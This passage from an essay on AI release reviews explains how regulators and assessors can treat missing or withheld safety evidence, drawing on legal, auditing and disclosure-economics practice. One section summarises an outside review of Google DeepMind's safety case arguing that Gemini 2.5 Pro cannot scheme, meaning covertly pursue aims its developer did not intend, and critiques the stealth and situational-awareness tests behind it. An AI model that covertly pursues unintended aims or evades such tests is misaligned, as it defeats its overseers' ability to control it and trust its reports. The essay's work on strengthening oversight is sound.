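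The last condition discourages developers from withholding evidence until they are about to be caught. If a developer could claim protection at any time, it could hide T-08, wait to see whether the assessors asked for the computing logs, and confess the next morning if they did, without risking a penalty. Under this condition, a developer that waits risks losing protection, because it doesn't know what the assessors will ask for next.

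A knowing omission or a false statement should not qualify for full protection, but a voluntary confession should still reduce the fine substantially. Otherwise, a new chief executive who discovers that a predecessor hid T-08 has a strong reason to keep hiding it. Facebook got a reduction for admitting its infringements after the Commission had sent formal objections, and a developer that comes forward before anyone suspects a problem deserves a larger one. The same protection should apply to employees who report their own part in an omission, since they often know about it first.

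Even with a safe harbour, the assessor has to decide whether to report an omission that the developer did not correct in time. An assessor that depends on the developer for access may hesitate to write a sentence that could cost the developer $1.2 billion, and may persuade itself that the omission was minor. The assessor should therefore routinely report every missing test to the regulator, with the dates and the developer's explanation, and let the regulator decide what kind of fault it was.

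## Reaching a decision when evidence is missing

A regulator may need months to work out why a test was missing from the register. But the release decision is due on 23 July, and some evidence will probably still be missing then. For example, the developer may never have finished its novice trial, or the contractor who graded it may refuse to talk. Decision-makers should have a rule for such gaps before the review begins, because a pending launch makes it tempting to invent a lenient one.

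### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence isn't good enough. If assessors had to show that a model was dangerous, a developer would benefit from losing T-08, since the assessors would have less evidence. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, losing T-08 counts against approval. The developer's argument includes the claim that the model fails the bioweapon questions even after extra training, and without T-08 there is little or nothing to support that claim.

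Safety regulators often put the burden of proof on the company, which can usually supply missing evidence more easily than anyone else. In US Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearings, the applicant normally bears this burden. In Britain, an employer on trial for failing to do what was "reasonably practicable" to keep people safe must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

The burden of proof determines only who has to make the case. How convincing that case must be depends on the standard of proof, which can be lower than certainty. Developers can fairly object to a review that requires certainty, because nobody can prove a model harmless and useful models would never reach medical researchers.

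How confident an assessor must be to approve a model depends on how high the risk would be if the safety argument is wrong. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the objective was a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. If an assessor is 95% confident that a model meets this objective, but the yearly chance would be one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about 5% of one in 1,000, or one in 20,000. This is 500 times the objective, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. The assessor would need to be about 99.99% confident to get close to the objective, and that is hard to imagine for any current frontier model.

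Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point to a more workable standard from British safety regulation, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. The duty holder (whoever is responsible for the risk) can stop reducing it only when the burden of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer that skipped a reasonably practicable test would struggle to meet this standard. The standard also needs an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of the burden, and British regulators normally set one. Otherwise, a developer racing its competitors could argue that any delay is too great a burden.

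### Where AI safety cases fall short of established practice

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI safety cases start too late. Developers and researchers mostly treat the safety case as something to write once the model exists, and argue that the model is safe to deploy because tests have found no serious problem. In aerospace, by contrast, engines are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and bird-strike testing is only one of many checks.

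AI reviews are especially vulnerable to missing evidence. If a safety case rests on a few tests from the last weeks before release, losing one can remove most of the support for a claim. A developer that had also recorded which hazardous material it removed from the training data, and why it expected that to help, would still have that record as evidence.

Feakins and colleagues also want developers to keep a log of hazards and to document the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards. The duty holder then has to accept that risk or do more to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues found one published framework that gave evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but no argument connecting the two. A reviewer of such a case can't tell how much a missing test matters, because nobody has explained what the test was for.

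Some of this may not transfer to AI. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may work poorly on systems this unpredictable, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the suitability of safety cases for general-purpose AI as contested. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, has argued that writing safety cases distorts people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. On that view, his criticism applies mainly to safety cases written at the end of development.

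### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. To do so, the model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind cited the model's poor performance on tests of these abilities.

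Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, used this document to find out how outsiders should conduct a review. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. Their main steps were:

1. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they did not all follow the first opinion they heard.
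2. They checked which system, users, period and decision the case covered.
3. They worked out for themselves how the model could cause severe harm, to see whether DeepMind had missed anything.
4. They went through the argument looking for defeaters, which are doubts that would undo a claim if they proved correct.
5. They asked how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
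6. They built counter-cases.

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous, which suits a review in which the developer bears the burden of proof. It has to prove less than the risk cases that Clymer and colleagues recommended. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

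The reviewers built three counter-cases. In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not show that the model lacked the dangerous abilities. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, for instance, checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. In the second, they argued that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying how it would work. In the third, they argued that testing a model is not enough without also checking the organisation, such as its control over updates.

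The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on these tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. They also challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and no stealth was needed to cause it. The reviewers could make this objection without inside access.

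The reviewers needed DeepMind to answer other questions. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or regarded it as exploratory research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They had to write their own definition of severe harm and description of the system, though DeepMind may already have had better ones.

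The review also ended after one round, so the criticisms were published without a point-by-point reply from DeepMind, which may have had easy answers to some of them. The reviewers judged the document by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They acknowledged that its shortcomings reflected the state of the field, and praised it for being unusually explicit about its argument.

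The reviewers said that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analysis before doing more work. Many of their concerns had already come up in the first reading. A review could therefore begin with a week-long completeness check, and the 45 days of reading time would start only once the package passed. The whole project took about 78 working days of effort, though the reviewers did not rerun any tests. Six full-time reviewers could do the same work in under three weeks, which would leave time for the developer to reply.

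### What silence reveals

A developer that refuses to answer such questions may have something to hide. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, silence is always a sign of bad news.

Five developers, for example, might have models with safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If none of them publishes its score, a reviewer who knows the range will assume that each model scores about 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The three remaining models average 30, which gives the developer with 50 a reason to publish. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Only the developer with 10 remains silent, and the reviewer can infer from its silence that it has the lowest score.

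If this always happened, reviews would hardly need disclosure rules. But the argument assumes that reviewers can verify the scores, that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows each developer has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that company managers can keep quiet even about information they could release without reducing future earnings, because shareholders don't know whether they have any information to disclose. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news.

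AI assessors are often in the same position as those shareholders. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of a bad result, and the developer will disclose the result only if it is good. The developer will then be silent if the result is bad or if it never ran the test. If the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, silence raises the probability that the result is, or would have been, bad from 20% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%.

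| Assessor's estimate of the chance that the developer ran the test | Chance of a bad result, after silence | Chance that the developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 95% | 83% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column includes tests that would have gone badly but were never run, while the last column includes only results that the developer has and is hiding.

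A developer with a bad result benefits if assessors are unsure which tests it runs. An evidence register removes most of that uncertainty. If the register lists the test and the developer withholds the result, the bottom row applies. If a reliable register doesn't list the test, the situation is close to the top row, and the assessor can treat the test as one nobody has run. The developer still has to support its claim, but the assessor has little reason to suspect concealment.

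A developer might also withhold a good result because the transcripts contain hazardous biology or a valuable training method, so a missing result does not always mean a bad one. Refusing to show the transcripts to a cleared assessor in a secure room is much harder to justify, and therefore far more suspicious than a redaction in a public report.

### Adverse inference and absent witnesses

Courts use similar reasoning when they draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion that missing evidence would have counted against the party that failed to produce it. In a safety review, the assessors could assume that withheld T-08 transcripts show the dangerous ability. Unlike a fine, this assumption doesn't require proof that the developer meant to mislead, and the developer can overturn it by producing the transcripts.

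It is fair to count missing evidence against a party only if that party could have produced it. In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court said that failing to call a witness counts against a party who has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce that witness. The prosecutor had commented on the absence of the defendant's wife, and the court held that the comment was improper because the law at the time did not let her testify for her husband.

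British courts use common sense to decide whether to infer anything from a witness's absence. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), an employer had not called the staff who turned down a job applicant, and the UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to draw an inference from their absence. Relevant considerations included whether the witness was available, what they could have been expected to say, what other evidence there was and how much the point mattered.

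Assessors should distinguish between people the developer can produce and people it can't. If the developer forbids a current engineer to meet them, they can reasonably infer that his account would have hurt its case. They can infer the same if it refuses to release a former test lead from her confidentiality agreement. But if the developer has done its part to help her speak, her refusal to do so should not count against it.

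A former employee's refusal to be interviewed is weak evidence of a bad result, because people have many reasons to refuse. Suppose 50% of those who know of a bad result would refuse, and 40% of those who know of none would too. If the chance of a bad result was 20% beforehand, a refusal raises it to only about 24%.

The gap remains, however, even if the assessors draw no inference from it. If the former test lead was the only person who could explain how she chose her prompt, the assessors still don't know how she chose it. They shouldn't assume that she manipulated the test, but they also can't accept that part of the safety case as proven, so the developer may fail to get approval even though it has done nothing wrong.

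### The auditor's four opinions

Financial auditors often deal with missing evidence and have standard ways to report it. They can give one of four opinions, which could apply to the biological-weapons claim as follows.

| Opinion | What the auditor has concluded | Example from a safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | There is enough evidence, and the claim holds | The tests support the claim, including those after extra training |
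| Qualified | The claim holds except for a problem or gap with limited effects | The evidence covers text, but the tests of image uploads are missing |
| Adverse | There is enough evidence, and it undermines the claim as a whole | The model repeatedly crosses the danger threshold in valid tests |
| Disclaimer | Too much is missing to give any opinion | The developer withholds every test after extra training |

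The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 3101*, an unqualified opinion means that the auditor followed PCAOB standards and found the accounts as a whole fair in all material respects.

A scope limitation, which keeps the auditor from necessary evidence, can lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), from Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, the choice depends on the misstatements that the missing evidence could have revealed. If their possible effects are material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the effects could be both material and pervasive, for example by extending to a large part of the accounts, the auditor disclaims an opinion. An adverse opinion would be wrong in either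 case, because it requires enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are misstated.

The auditor's response also depends on who imposed the limitation. If management did, the auditor must ask it to remove the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must normally tell the board and look for another way to get the evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion. PCAOB's *AS 3105* is more direct, stating that the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly limits the audit.

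The American standard also distinguishes between evidence that doesn't exist yet and evidence the auditor couldn't get. Nobody can know in advance how a model will behave after a year of use, so the absence of that evidence isn't a scope limitation. The auditor judges whether the evidence available now supports the developer's forecast. But if transcripts existed and the developer's 90-day deletion policy destroyed them, their absence is a scope limitation, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

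Both standards require precise wording. PCAOB does not allow an auditor to write "except for the limitation on our work", because the exception must concern the limitation's possible effects. An assessor should therefore write "except for the possibility that extra training brings out the ability" rather than "except that we did not see T-08". Readers can then see which possibility the assessor has not ruled out. Under the Irish standard, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. The same rule would stop a developer from advertising a favourable opinion on one test when its assessors had disclaimed an opinion on the whole safety case.

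Qualified opinions need more caution in safety reviews than in accounting. An error in the value of a warehouse may leave the rest of a company's accounts usable, but an inability argument depends on every step. If one step has no support, neither does the conclusion, so the gap is pervasive even if it concerns a single test. A qualified opinion makes sense mainly when the developer can separate the affected part of the system, for instance by releasing the model without image uploads.

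### Obtain, substitute, narrow or refuse

An opinion describes how good the evidence is, but the decision-maker still has to choose what to do about the model, and can work through four options in order. The novice trial, T-11, which the developer stopped after six of its twenty participants, shows how the options differ.

1. Obtain the evidence. On 10 June, the assessors ask the developer to finish the trial. If that takes ten weeks, the results arrive on 19 August and the decision has to wait. A lack of budget is a poor excuse for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.
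2. Find a substitute that could have revealed the same bad news. Two independent biologists could regrade the six completed sessions, which would make up for a contractor who won't talk. They couldn't make up for the fourteen missing participants. More written questions wouldn't either, because the trial measures what people manage to do with the model's help.
3. Narrow the approved use until the remaining evidence supports it. The developer might release the model with its biology features blocked, or only to vetted researchers.
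4. Refuse approval for now, and state in writing which evidence would change the answer.

The third option is often the most useful, but the narrower use needs evidence of its own. If the developer blocks biology questions, it has to show that the block works. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, in which the decision was narrower still. Its claim was only that further work could make the agent ready to deploy, which was enough to decide whether to fund that work.

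Narrowing also reduces the harm if the safety argument is wrong. In the earlier calculation, 5% doubt and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster gave an overall risk 500 times the objective. If limiting access cut that chance to one in 100,000, the overall risk would fall to about six times the objective. That is still too high, but further safeguards might reduce it to the objective.

The decision-maker should consider why the evidence is missing when choosing how far to narrow the approved use. If the developer is withholding it, the approved use should be safe even if the missing result is as bad as the assessors fear. If the evidence is missing for reasons outside the developer's control, the assessors can use their ordinary estimate of the risk.

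A narrow approval should also specify when it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. An approval for 500 vetted researchers would then end if the developer opened access to the public, added a new tool or trained the model further, even if nobody had proved that the change was dangerous.

Sometimes the person in charge will approve a release that the assessors could not support, perhaps because the model is urgently needed to defend against an attack. That person should have to sign a statement identifying the missing evidence, the risk they are accepting and their reasons for not waiting, and the assessors should get a copy before the release.
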